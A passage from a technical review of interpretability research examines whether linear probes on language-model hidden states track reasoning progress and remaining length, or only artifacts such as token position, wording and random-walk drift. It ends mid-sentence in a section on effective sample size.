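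The researchers' explanation is that a counting prompt contains a number that determines the length, so the probe can use any direction that tracks this number, whether or not that direction is related to length elsewhere. Ordinary questions contain no such number, so the probe has to find something more general. This seems right, and the successes would be hard to explain if the probe had only memorised typical lengths. But transfer between ordinary datasets was uneven too. Llama's probe from OpenThoughts had an error 1.54 times the constant's on GSM8K, although both datasets consist largely of worked problems.

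### Errors that no probe could avoid

Resampling shows how much of a probe's error comes from randomness in the model's writing. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions ten times. A single answer differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. A predictor that had seen nine answers to each question would thus still be off by about 35 tokens, and the probe was off by 42.3. By this measure, the probe closed 69 per cent of the gap between the constant-median baseline and the best error one could expect, and the surface features closed 34 per cent. Including each answer in its own median lowers the average difference to 30.0 tokens, which slightly understates the spread because the answer helps to set its own target.

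Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured the spread for progress on MATH-500 problems. It was 0.027 for Qwen3-4B, 0.059 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 0.065 for Qwen3-0.6B. As a share of the progress made so far, it was 6.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B, 14 per cent for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 17 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B. This share generally shrank as the traces advanced.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the highest possible accuracy, for comparison with the 30 to 36 per cent reported. Suppose a predictor always gave the average progress of the possible continuations, and these averages fell evenly within the bins, which are 0.1 wide. A deviation of 0.027 would then put the true value in a different bin about 27 per cent of the time, so the ceiling for Qwen3-4B would be around 73 per cent. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same calculation gives a ceiling as low as 35 per cent, so a linear probe may already be close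 to the best possible accuracy. The comparison is loose because the two sets of questions differ, but there is far more room for a better predictor with the larger model. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's error of about 0.16 was also well above its limit of 0.027.

*Robust Length Prediction* (2026) treats the length of answers to a given prompt as heavy-tailed, meaning that most answers are of similar length and a few are much longer, which an average spread may not show. If nine answers out of ten run to 200 tokens and one to 2,200, the mean is 400 and the median 200. Predicting the mean gives an average absolute error of 360 tokens, and predicting the median gives 200. Merzouk and colleagues train their probes to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the mean, but score them by absolute error, which favours predicting the median. With long tails, this puts the probes at a slight disadvantage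 against a baseline that always predicts the median, so their margin over it may be somewhat understated.

The choice of early words accounts for some of the variation. In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), researchers took the beginning of an existing reasoning trace and replaced only its first token. The model then wrote more if the new token was one that typically starts longer reasoning, and less if it was typical of shorter reasoning. One word can therefore change how much the model has left to write, even when the rest of the text it is given is identical. This complicates the best-known result in Merzouk and colleagues' study.

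### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they are about to reconsider something. If a model estimates how much more it will write, the estimate should rise at that point. Merzouk and colleagues found 55 "Wait" tokens in Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K questions. The predicted remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average, and it rose in 95 per cent of cases. Of the 7,938 distinct tokens in these answers, "Wait" had the largest average effect on the prediction. At 5,500 comparison tokens from similar positions in other answers, the prediction fell by 0.7 on average, while the true remaining length falls by one at each token.

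In one answer, the model had just written a person's age in bold, and the probe's prediction of how many tokens remained had dropped as low as 6, as it might at the end of a solution. About 800 tokens were still to come. At "Wait", the prediction rose from 71 to 277, and it stayed between 194 and 271 over the next six tokens. This was a move in the right direction, but the prediction was still more than 500 tokens too low. That was fairly typical, since 53 of the 55 cases came from the quarter of answers on which the probe did worst.

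Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may just have learned to add about 73 to its estimate whenever "Wait" appears, because the word tends to come before a lot of further text in the training traces. The comparison tokens matched on position and on the probe's general accuracy, but they were different words. The estimate stayed high after "Wait", so the probe cannot be responding only to the current token. However, later tokens attend to earlier ones, so their states could contain the information that "Wait" came shortly before.

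Comparing the 55 cases with each other would be more informative, because the word alone could not explain a larger jump in cases where the model went on to write more. The researchers measured the effect for only one word, one small model and one dataset, because the stronger models rarely retract anything on GSM8K.

Eisenstadt and colleagues had seen a similar effect on normalised progress. In their data, "again", "hmm", "wait" and "problem" lowered the predicted progress most, and "right", "so" and "okay" raised it. They connect the drops to hesitation, which makes sense for "hmm" but less for "problem", a word that appears near the start of a trace in sentences like "I have this problem". A probe that had learned which words appear early in a trace would also predict less progress there. The drops at the start of a second solution are better evidence because they are harder to attribute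 to a single word, though the researchers illustrate this with only one trace.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) uses progress estimates to choose the word that opens each new reasoning step, in order to find short solutions. The method only needs the estimate to rank "Then" above "Wait", and a probe that gives each word a fixed score could do that. Since changing a word can change how much the model goes on to write, such scores may be good predictors without showing that the model has an estimate of its own.

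### When the answer settles before the reasoning ends

All these labels are based on token counts. A model may settle on its answer early and keep writing, in which case the token count no longer measures its progress on the problem.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured when a model commits to its answer. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, closed the reasoning, and added a phrase that made the model answer at once. They took the probability of the answer's first token as the model's confidence, and defined the *commitment boundary* as the sentence that raised confidence the most. If confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence.

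Every trace has a largest rise, so the evidence that models settle suddenly is the size of that rise. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its final level. The boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the tokens in traces from Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, depending on the dataset, and after 43 to 68 per cent in those from gpt-oss-20b.

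These figures depend on how the traces were selected. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised the confidence by less than 0.5. The second rule makes traces with a big jump in confidence more common in the sample.

They call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems. With a fifth of the numbers changed after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95 per cent of runs. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 72 per cent for the later part and 27 per cent for the earlier part. The earlier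 part matters more, but changing half of the numbers in the later part still changed the answer in 28 per cent of runs. The model evidently uses that text to some extent, even if it would have given the same answer without it. The researchers also warn against concluding that the later text is useless.

If the model settles on its answer at token 180 of a 1,000-token gemma trace, normalised progress at that point is 0.18 and 820 tokens remain. Both numbers are correct and useful for predicting when the reply will arrive, but they are poor measures of how much of the problem the model has solved. Eisenstadt and colleagues' hypothesis was about closeness to the final answer, but their labels, like those of the other two studies, measure closeness to the end of the text.

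The same distinction applies to the result for "Wait". Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often hedges and rechecks after the boundary without changing its answer. A "Wait" of that kind adds text, so a higher estimate of the remaining length would be accurate, even though the model is no further from solving the problem.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these moments are more meaningful. In two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the model's apparent belief about the answer shifted a lot. Results were inconsistent on whether the words and the shifts happened at the same moment.

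Boppana and colleagues mainly find that how early a model settles on an answer depends on the question. They trained probes to predict which of four options the model would finally choose, and had another language model judge, from the text of the same partial reasoning, whether it contained an answer yet. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions require recall, the probes were highly accurate from the start, while the answer appeared in the text only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved together. Scalena and colleagues find that the choice of model matters more than the difficulty of the question. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that a model can answer without reasoning. This removes many of the easy questions, on which Boppana and colleagues saw the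 earliest settling.

Ordinary linear probes, applied to one token at a time, predicted the final choice at about chance level in every layer. Boppana and colleagues needed probes that pool the states of many tokens, weighting some more than others. Scalena and colleagues' probes for the commitment boundary also pool several sentences, and include a nonlinear step. By contrast, probes can partly recover progress and remaining length from a single token's state. Although these studies used different models, single-token progress probes seem unlikely to work by detecting that the answer is settled.

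An answer probe can appear to find a model's decision when it has found only the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong option while weighing several. From the model's hidden state one token earlier, a probe could identify the option about to appear 97 per cent of the time, but the final answer only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for guessing. Near the end of the reasoning, accuracy on the final answer was at chance level sixteen tokens before the model wrote it and 86 per cent one token before.

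But in Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on, a probe that used the whole preceding text recovered the final answer more easily than the option the model would name next. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe between the two experiments, and they say they cannot tell which change caused the difference.

The objection also applies to progress. A last-layer state has to determine the next token, so a probe may predict high progress near the end partly because the model is about to write closing words. The objection does not apply to the commitment boundary, which Scalena and colleagues located by making the model answer rather than by probing. They acknowledge that their method has a different weakness, since demanding an immediate answer may make the model commit to one earlier than it otherwise would.

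*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a case where the decision comes late, in a model that reasons about whether to act or abstain. Probes for the decision had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, about the same as the roughly 0.63 available from the text alone. At the end the AUROC was 0.976, though by then the reasoning may have stated the decision. Most tokens in such a trace come before the decision, whereas most tokens in the gemma traces came after the answer had settled. A reading of 0.5 on a progress bar would therefore fall before the decision in one model and long after it in the other. Comparing traces of equal length that settle at different points would show whether a progress probe responds to this difference.

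## Could the probe be reading only token position and typical length?

A probe for normalised progress could score well by reading the token's position and dividing it by a typical length, even if the model had no estimate of its own progress. How well this works depends on how accurately the probe can read position from the hidden states and how much trace lengths vary.

### How position gets into hidden states

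If every token could attend to every other, attention alone would ignore order, and shuffling the input would produce the same vectors in shuffled order. Most models therefore include an explicit position signal. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer, so the residual stream carries position from the start. Most newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which adds nothing to the residual stream. Inside each attention block, it rotates the vectors that attention compares by angles proportional to their tokens' positions. Position then affects the comparison only through the distance between the two tokens.

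Models can also pick up position without such a signal. Haviv and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model without position vectors had a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the model with learned vectors. By the middle layers, probes recovered position about equally well from both models. The model without position vectors also relied on order, since its average loss on a token rose from about 4 to about 11 when the researchers shuffled the tokens before it.

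The result was very different for a model that fills in missing words using attention in both directions. Its perplexity was 147 without a position signal and about 4 with one. This suggests that the difference between the models comes from the causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones.

### Why the causal mask reveals position

The simplest case needs no training. Suppose that token t spreads its attention evenly over the t tokens it can see, including itself. Suppose also that their vectors v₁, …, v_t are independent, and that every entry has mean 0 and variance σ². Attention then outputs the average

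a = (v₁ + … + v_t) / t

The variances of independent numbers add, so each entry of the sum has variance tσ². Dividing the sum by t divides its variance by t², which leaves σ²/t. With σ² = 1, the variance is 1 at the first token, 0.1 at the tenth and 0.01 at the hundredth.

A state has hundreds of entries, so one state is enough to estimate this variance. With 768 independent entries that follow a bell curve, the estimate would typically be off by about 5 per cent, which is about five tokens at the hundredth token and about fifty at the thousandth.

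In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi and colleagues derived the 1/t rule for an untrained network with standard random weights, whose attention is spread almost evenly across tokens. The variance of individual entries in each state depends on position even after the transformer rescales the state to a standard size before the next block. Chi and colleagues' probe did better when the untrained network had more layers. In a trained model, the lowest layer followed the rule closely, but higher layers departed from it.

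A linear probe could not use this signal directly. Every entry of *a* averages zero at every position, so any weighted sum of the entries also averages zero, and only the sum's spread changes with position. Haviv and colleagues and Chi and colleagues both used small nonlinear networks as probes, which can measure spread.

A fixed marker at the start of every text can help a linear probe read token position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of a model without position signals can recover absolute position, and *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) explains how. If token t attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, the start marker has a weight of 1/t in the output. Measuring the output along the marker's direction then gives 1/t, provided that the other tokens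 contribute nothing in that direction. This value falls by 0.05 between tokens 10 and 20, but by only 0.00001 between tokens 1,000 and 1,010. The 2023 proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so training may not find them.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes another source of position information. The averages at neighbouring tokens include nearly all the same vectors, so they point in similar directions. In the simple case above, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) between the outputs at tokens m and t is √(m/t), where m is the earlier token. It is 0.95 for tokens 10 and 11, and 0.5 for tokens 10 and 40.

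Zuo and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar to the current one, which would happen about 50 per cent of the time by chance. After the first layer, the figure was at least 97 per cent in untrained networks and 80 to 95 per cent in trained ones. By the last layer of the trained networks, it was still 76 to 85 per cent. The same score computed from variance was less reliable there, at 43 to 85 per cent.

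However, a probe given one state at a time cannot compare neighbouring states. Zuo and colleagues' probe did poorly on the states of untrained networks, which seems to conflict with Chi and colleagues' result. Zuo and colleagues trained the probe on the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on 0 to 4, whereas Chi and colleagues used random vectors as input, and this difference may matter. With only five digits to learn from, the probe may have relied on directions specific to those digits.

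The causal mask alone may also give a model only rough information about position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes models trained on data in which certain positions mattered more than others. Models with only a causal mask learned this bias at the beginning of the sequence, while those with explicit position signals learned it at both ends.

Models with RoPE have a causal mask too. Each token's attention weights must sum to 1, so if all comparisons come out equal, the tenth token gives each visible token a weight of 0.1 and the hundredth gives each 0.01, with or without RoPE. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri measured how much absolute position helps to predict attention once the distance between tokens is known (*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, 2026). In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, removing the mask cut this "leakage"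 to between 9 and 35 per cent of its original level. They did not retrain the models without the mask, so the split between the mask and other sources is approximate.

Another source is the first token, which can attend only to itself. In the Llama and Mistral models, this token is always the same start marker, so its state is the same in every prompt and later tokens can use it as a fixed reference. Most of the leakage occurred in the first 25 tokens of 256-token texts.

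All this suggests that a late token's exact position is hard to recover in many models. But a progress probe doesn't need the exact position. A 5 per cent error in position changes its estimate of progress by at most 0.05.

### How far counting goes

Suppose half of a model's traces are 100 tokens long and half are 200. Up to token 100, a predictor given only the token count should predict halfway between the two possible values. After that, the trace must be a long one.

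| Token | 50 | 100 | 101 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in a short trace | 0.50 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| Progress in a long trace | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Best guess from the count | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.505 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

At token j, up to 100, the guess is off by j/400 in both traces. For one trace of each length, the errors total 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100)/400 = 25.25. Dividing by the 300 tokens gives a mean error of about 0.084, compared with 0.25 for always guessing one half. The guesses account for 83 per cent of the variance in progress. A classifier that only counted tokens could choose the correct tenth of the trace about 70 per cent of the time.

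The best guess drops from 0.75 to 0.505 as the count passes 100, so a fall in a progress readout need not mean the model has reconsidered anything. Real traces vary in length more smoothly than these, so drops from counting alone would usually be gentler.

Knowing the type of problem helps even more. If all the short traces came from arithmetic problems and all the long ones from geometry problems, the count and the topic together would give an error of zero. The very accurate length predictors for separate BBEH tasks rely on this shortcut.

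### Better baselines and matched tokens

Comparing the probe with a token counter can address this problem, but the choice of counter matters. In the two-length example, dividing the token count by the average length of 150 and capping the result at 1 gives a mean error of 0.139. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues used this kind of formula. A probe with an error of 0.10 would beat it but still do worse than the best counter. A fairer baseline would use the average progress at each token count in the training traces as its prediction. Adding a length forecast from the prompt would make the baseline stronger. Merzouk and colleagues' countdown does something similar for remaining length.

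Another remedy is to compare only tokens at the same position. At token 60, a 100-token trace is 60 per cent complete and a 200-token trace is 30 per cent complete, but a probe that only counted tokens would give the same reading for both. Merzouk and colleagues matched positions to within 100 tokens when they compared "Wait" with other tokens, so counting is a poor explanation for the jump they found.

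In the two-length example, matching excludes a third of the data, because tokens 101 to 200 of the long traces have no counterparts in the short ones. Matched tokens can also differ in topic, and a probe could use the topic to tell long traces from short ones. Sampling many traces for the same problem, and matching tokens within each problem, would remove most of this shortcut. Even then, the choice of method might become clear early in the trace and reveal the likely length.

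### Regressing position out

Matching discards data, so another option is to keep every token and try to remove position from the hidden states. The researcher fits a linear regression on the training traces that predicts each entry of the hidden state from the token's position, subtracts the predictions, and trains the probe on what is left. Before testing the probe, the researcher subtracts the same regression's predictions from the test states. On the training data, no linear readout of the states correlates with position after the subtraction.

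This removes only straight-line relationships. Suppose an entry has the values 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 at tokens 1 to 5. The best-fitting straight line gives −1, 5, 11, 17 and 23, so the remainders are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. They show no overall rise or fall, but they still separate the middle token from the ends, so a classifier for stages of a trace could use them.

Real hidden states do contain curves of this kind. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each state into four parts:

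state = overall mean + position part + text part + remainder

The position part is the average state at a given token number over many texts, and the text part is the average state within one text, each minus the overall mean. In GPT-2, the position part follows a smooth spiral that occupies about 11 or 12 dimensions and is nearly at right angles to the text part. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar split.

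Subtracting the average at each token position removes both linear and nonlinear effects of position, as long as they are the same in every text. A reliable average requires enough texts at each position, which is a problem for the few longest traces.

The position and text parts of the hidden states were less cleanly separated in the newer Llama 2 than in GPT-2. Song and Zhong found that the size of the position part, relative to the states with the overall mean subtracted, was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, depending on the texts. The average cosine similarity between the two parts was about 0.05 or less in GPT-2, but 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2. A probe could still read token position from a small position part by giving it large weights.

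Removing a single direction does even less. Ruscio and colleagues found the direction in a Llama model's states that best predicted position. Removing it reduced the leakage into attention by 3 per cent, whereas switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads (the parallel units within attention blocks) reduced it by 17 per cent.

### When removing position removes progress

Subtracting the average at each token number can also remove too much. Suppose that one entry of the hidden state holds the exact progress of every token in the two-length example. Up to token 100, the subtraction leaves j/400 in the short traces and −j/400 in the long ones. After that it leaves zero, because only long traces contribute to the average. About 17 per cent of the variance remains. A probe trained on this remainder would detect no progress in the second half of the long traces, even though the model's estimate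 there was perfect.

Subtracting the progress predicted from token position leaves only the part of progress that position cannot predict. If all traces had the same length, nothing would be left, because position and progress would be the same quantity on different scales. A probe that fails after the subtraction may have been reading only token position, but the model may also have had a real estimate of progress that happened to agree with the position-based prediction. Success is more informative, though topic and typical length could still explain it.

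The same ambiguity affects other controls. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* attributes the probes' success to format because accuracy fell to chance once the researchers regressed out the source of each task, the number of answer options and the length of the response. If each kind of reasoning came from its own source, regressing out the source would also have removed any real difference between them. The conclusion therefore needs other evidence. The paper provides some by showing that the model's written reasoning matched the expected kind only 42.5 per cent of the time, when chance would give 33.3 per cent.

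### A signal that survived the controls

In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of progress: whether a reasoning trace has already reached a correct solution. They wanted to stop models from rechecking correct answers. In 61 traces on MATH-500 problems, they took the last 20 tokens of the first correct solution and the 20 tokens after it. They trained a linear classifier on one late layer of Qwen3-8B to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on held-out traces.

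| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Token number, normalised progress and trace length only | 50.3% |
| Hidden states with those three features regressed out | 86.4% |
| Hidden states, groups matched on normalised progress | 86.1% |
| Hidden states, boundaries swapped between traces | 48.5% |
| Single tokens and token pairs only | 63.4% |
| Hidden states with those wording features regressed out | 84.6% |

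The position controls were easy to pass in this design. Every trace contributed 20 tokens from each side of the boundary, and the boundary came at a different point in each trace, so a token's position was almost no help in predicting its side, even before any regression. A probe for normalised progress could not pass the same control, because one of the control's three features is the quantity the probe is trained to predict.

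Wording was a more serious alternative explanation, since solutions often end with a phrase that announces the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the 20 tokens after correct solutions with the 20 tokens after incorrect ones, where the preceding phrases are similar. Across the ends of 725 solutions, a new classifier trained on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.87, while one that used only wording had 0.54. But only 29 of the 725 solutions were incorrect. In the 11 traces that contained a failed attempt followed by a correct one, the AUROC was 0.85, but with so few traces the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.71.

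These results make it hard to explain the boundary signal by token position or by simple features of the wording. Another model, QwQ, wrote the traces and Qwen3-8B only processed them, so the results don't show that Qwen3-8B tracks its own success while it writes.

The same study also found a shortcut that token position does not capture. In 273 of the 284 training traces, the first attempt was correct, so a second attempt nearly always came after a correct solution. Wang and colleagues' full detector, a small recurrent network, had partly learned to recognise later attempts. After the researchers regressed out token position, its scores still separated first attempts from later ones with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding artificial traces in which a wrong attempt preceded a correct one lowered the AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. A progress probe could similarly rely on the number of paragraphs, equations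 or attempts so far, and controlling for token position would not reveal this.

### Separate streams for position and meaning

Removing position after training is difficult partly because ordinary models mix it with everything else. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) built a small encoder that keeps position and meaning in separate streams. Its tokens attend in both directions, so it has no causal mask to reveal position. Each token has 48 numbers for position and 720 for meaning. The two streams share attention weights and mix inside the feed-forward blocks, but each block writes back to them separately.

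The researchers fitted linear probes to texts of 512 tokens. One target was the token's place in the whole text, and another was its progress through its own segment, a stretch of text that ends at closing punctuation or a line break. The table gives the R² for layers 1 to 4, numbered from 0.

| Target | Position stream | Meaning stream |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the whole text | 0.89–0.98 | 0.26–0.35 |
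| Progress within the segment | 0.06 | 0.73–0.76 |

The probe for progress within a segment evidently did not depend on absolute position. The contrast was similar in an ordinary encoder with RoPE, where R² reached 0.73 for progress within the segment but did not exceed 0.32 for position in the text.

The meaning stream could still support a local count, because attention in this model also depends on the distance between tokens. The probe might also rely on typical sentence structure, such as a subject at the start and a full stop at the end. Neither would require the model to estimate how far a line of thought has progressed.

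Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders because these models cannot infer position from a causal mask, and they leave open whether the separation would work in models that generate text. In such a model, the mask could also put information about position into the meaning stream. The task would also be harder, because a model halfway through writing a sentence can only predict where it will end, whereas an encoder can get the sentence's length by attending to the full stop.

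## Can a sequence with no record of time still look ordered?

Hidden states could show apparent progress even if they held no token count or estimate of length. This can happen when the states drift, meaning each one is close to the one before and the small differences add up.

### A random walk that reads as progress

The simplest kind of drift is a random walk, in which each state equals the previous state plus a random step. Suppose a walk starts at zero and takes four steps, each along a different axis. A researcher draws a line from the first state to the last and measures how far along it each state lies, as a fraction of its length.

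| Step | State | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.75 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |

The readout increases by the same amount at every step, even though the walk has no step counter or target endpoint. The last state is the sum of all the steps, and the steps are at right angles to each other, so each step covers an equal share of the line from the start to the last state.

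Random steps in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles too. Take a walk of n steps in d dimensions, where the entries of each step are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The readout for state h_t is

r_t = (h_t · h_n) / ‖h_n‖²

The dot product of a step with itself is about d, and its dot product with any other step averages zero. The numerator is therefore about td and the denominator is about nd, so the readout is about t/n.

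To find the error, write h_t = (t/n)h_n + e_t. The first part has a readout of exactly t/n. The remainder e_t is independent of the final state, and each of its entries has variance t(n − t)/n. Dividing its spread along the line by the line's length, about √(nd), gives a typical error of

√((t/n)(1 − t/n)/d)

This error is largest halfway through the walk, where it equals 1/(2√d). With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/128, or just under 0.008, however many steps the walk has. In a walk of 1,000 steps, about 98 per cent of the steps move the readout forward. By comparison, the best probes in Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues' tests had average errors of about 0.14 or more.

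Testing on held-out tokens from the same walk would not reveal the problem. The line depends only on the first and last states, so every state between them is already held out, and the readout for those states is still about t/n.

The line from the first walk fails to track progress on a second, independent walk. The new steps are unrelated to that line, so the readout averages zero, with a typical deviation of √(t/(nd)). In 4,096 dimensions, this typical deviation is at most 1/64, or about 0.016, while true progress rises to 1. This is another reason to test probes on whole held-out traces.

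Adding up the lines from ten unrelated walks gives a single direction that tracks progress in all ten, with a typical error of at most about 0.05. The same direction fails on an eleventh walk. A good fit to a few training traces is therefore weak evidence, even for a probe with a single direction.

A random walk does carry some information about elapsed time, because its distance from the start grows roughly as √(td). Only a nonlinear probe could use that distance on a new walk, as with the variance signal from the causal mask.

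### Principal components of a walk are cosines

Unlike the line from start to end, which requires knowing which state came last, principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A leading component that rises steadily through a text does not by itself show that the model has a natural axis for time.

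Random walks produce the same picture. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that when a long walk has many more dimensions than steps, its position along component k follows

cos(πkt/n)

and that this component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore has about 61 per cent and the second about 15 per cent. The result doesn't require bell-curve steps, only steps with zero mean and finite variance that spread over enough dimensions.

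| Share of the walk completed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Second component | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The first component is monotone and nearly linear, with a straight line in time accounting for about 98.6 per cent of its variance. The second reverses direction halfway through, and plotting it against the first gives a parabola. A researcher could easily mistake the bend for a moment when the model moved from exploring a problem to solving it.

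Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* when they plotted how small transformers changed over training. Some of the curves bent towards one solution before heading for another. The researchers trusted these bends only because a separate measurement, the models' loss on new kinds of task, changed direction at the same points.

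A small number of important components is also weak evidence. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised a single input vector to make a language model reproduce the beginning of a text, then extended the target one token at a time. The successive vectors form a path ordered by text length. With their basic method, the paths needed an average of 31 to 83 components, depending on the model, to account for 99 per cent of the variance, in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Even a long random walk needs only about 66. Tarasov and colleagues stress that the low dimension is a property of the path the optimiser took, and that the full set of good solutions is much wider.

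One remedy is to fit the components on part of the sequence and apply them to the rest. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, did this with simulated walks in 100 dimensions. Components fitted to the first half of a walk lost most of their apparent importance in the second half.

Distances between states provide another check. In a high-dimensional random walk, the average squared distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them. If the states move steadily in one direction, the squared distance grows with the square of the number of steps. Moore and Ahmed used the linear relationship to argue that the evolution of an influenza virus, which looked two-dimensional on earlier maps, resembled a high-dimensional random walk.

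### How hidden states change along a text

Language-model states have two of the properties that can make a random walk look ordered, though they are not pure random walks. They resemble earlier states in the same text, and their statistics change with position. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

One test of resemblance measured how much of a token's state could be built from a weighted sum of the states before it. The previous 500 states accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 500 unrelated directions would account for only about 12 per cent of the variance of a vector equally likely to point in any direction. Real states are concentrated in some directions, so the true chance level is higher, but a large part of each state clearly carries over from earlier states.

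Much of the change is also slow. In short stories, the slowest tenth of the frequency range held about half of the signal's energy, compared with a tenth for states that were unrelated from token to token. Lubana and colleagues also trained a tool that splits each state into a part predictable from context and a part that is new. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable parts were much more alike within an event than across events. Some of the slow change therefore follows what happens in the story, so a readout could order the events by telling them apart, even if the states held no record of time.

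To study position, the researchers compared states at the same token number in many texts and estimated how many dimensions those states occupied. Their estimate is 1 divided by the average squared cosine similarity between states from different texts. If the states were spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the estimate would equal k. It rose steadily along the text in both models, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the states within each text. The similarity between tokens 5 to 20 places apart also changed with position.

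Lubana and colleagues interpret the rising dimension as a growing number of concepts in each state. That is plausible, since later tokens have more context to draw on. But the measure does not subtract the average state, so it would also rise if a component common to all texts faded. If that component's share of the squared length fell from a half to a fifth, and everything else was spread very widely, the estimate would climb from about 4 to about 25. A linear probe could use a fading common component directly, but not a wider spread around a fixed average.

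A random walk is also too simple a model because its states move ever further from the start, whereas a language model's states stay within a limited range. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed a walk that loses a fixed fraction α of its current state at every step. In high dimensions it first behaves like an ordinary random walk, then wanders at a nearly constant distance from the centre. At that stage, the expected readout on the line to the final state is (1 − α)^s at s steps before the end. With α = 0.01, this is 0.37 at 100 steps before the end and under 0.01 at 500. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, the readout would be almost flat for the first half and rise steeply near the end. Apparent progress over a whole trace therefore arises by accident most easily when the trace is short compared with the time the states take to lose their correlation with earlier ones.

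### A drift that every trace shares

A probe that works on new traces cannot owe its success to independent random walks. But traces may also drift in the same direction. Suppose the state at token t is

h_t = t·u + z_t

where u is the same in every trace and z_t is a separate random walk for each. A probe along u then gives a reading close to t on new traces as well as old ones, provided that u is large enough to stand out from the walk. PCA would find the direction too, because in a long walk with constant drift the first component picks out the drift.

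Accumulating context could produce this sort of shared drift. An attention head that averages equally over all visible tokens would give a 100-token prompt half the total weight at answer token 100, a quarter at token 300 and a tenth at token 900. If prompts and answers differ on average along some direction, the head's output would move steadily along it in every trace. This by-product of averaging would be the same at token 100 whether the answer was about to end or had 800 tokens to go. Comparing tokens at the same position in traces of different lengths, as in the previous section, would reveal this.

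A drift that follows the content of the text is harder to rule out. A probe that only distinguishes restatements of a problem from final answers could track normalised progress in both short and long traces, so it would outperform a token counter and pass the matched-position test. A useful baseline is a predictor given only the text up to the same token. If it matches the probe, the probe's performance is not evidence that the hidden states encode anything beyond the typical course of a solution.

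### A thousand tokens can be worth five

Drift also makes chance results look significant. Ordinary significance tests assume that observations are independent, but a token's state is often close to its neighbour's. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

For an average over n tokens, the usual formula is

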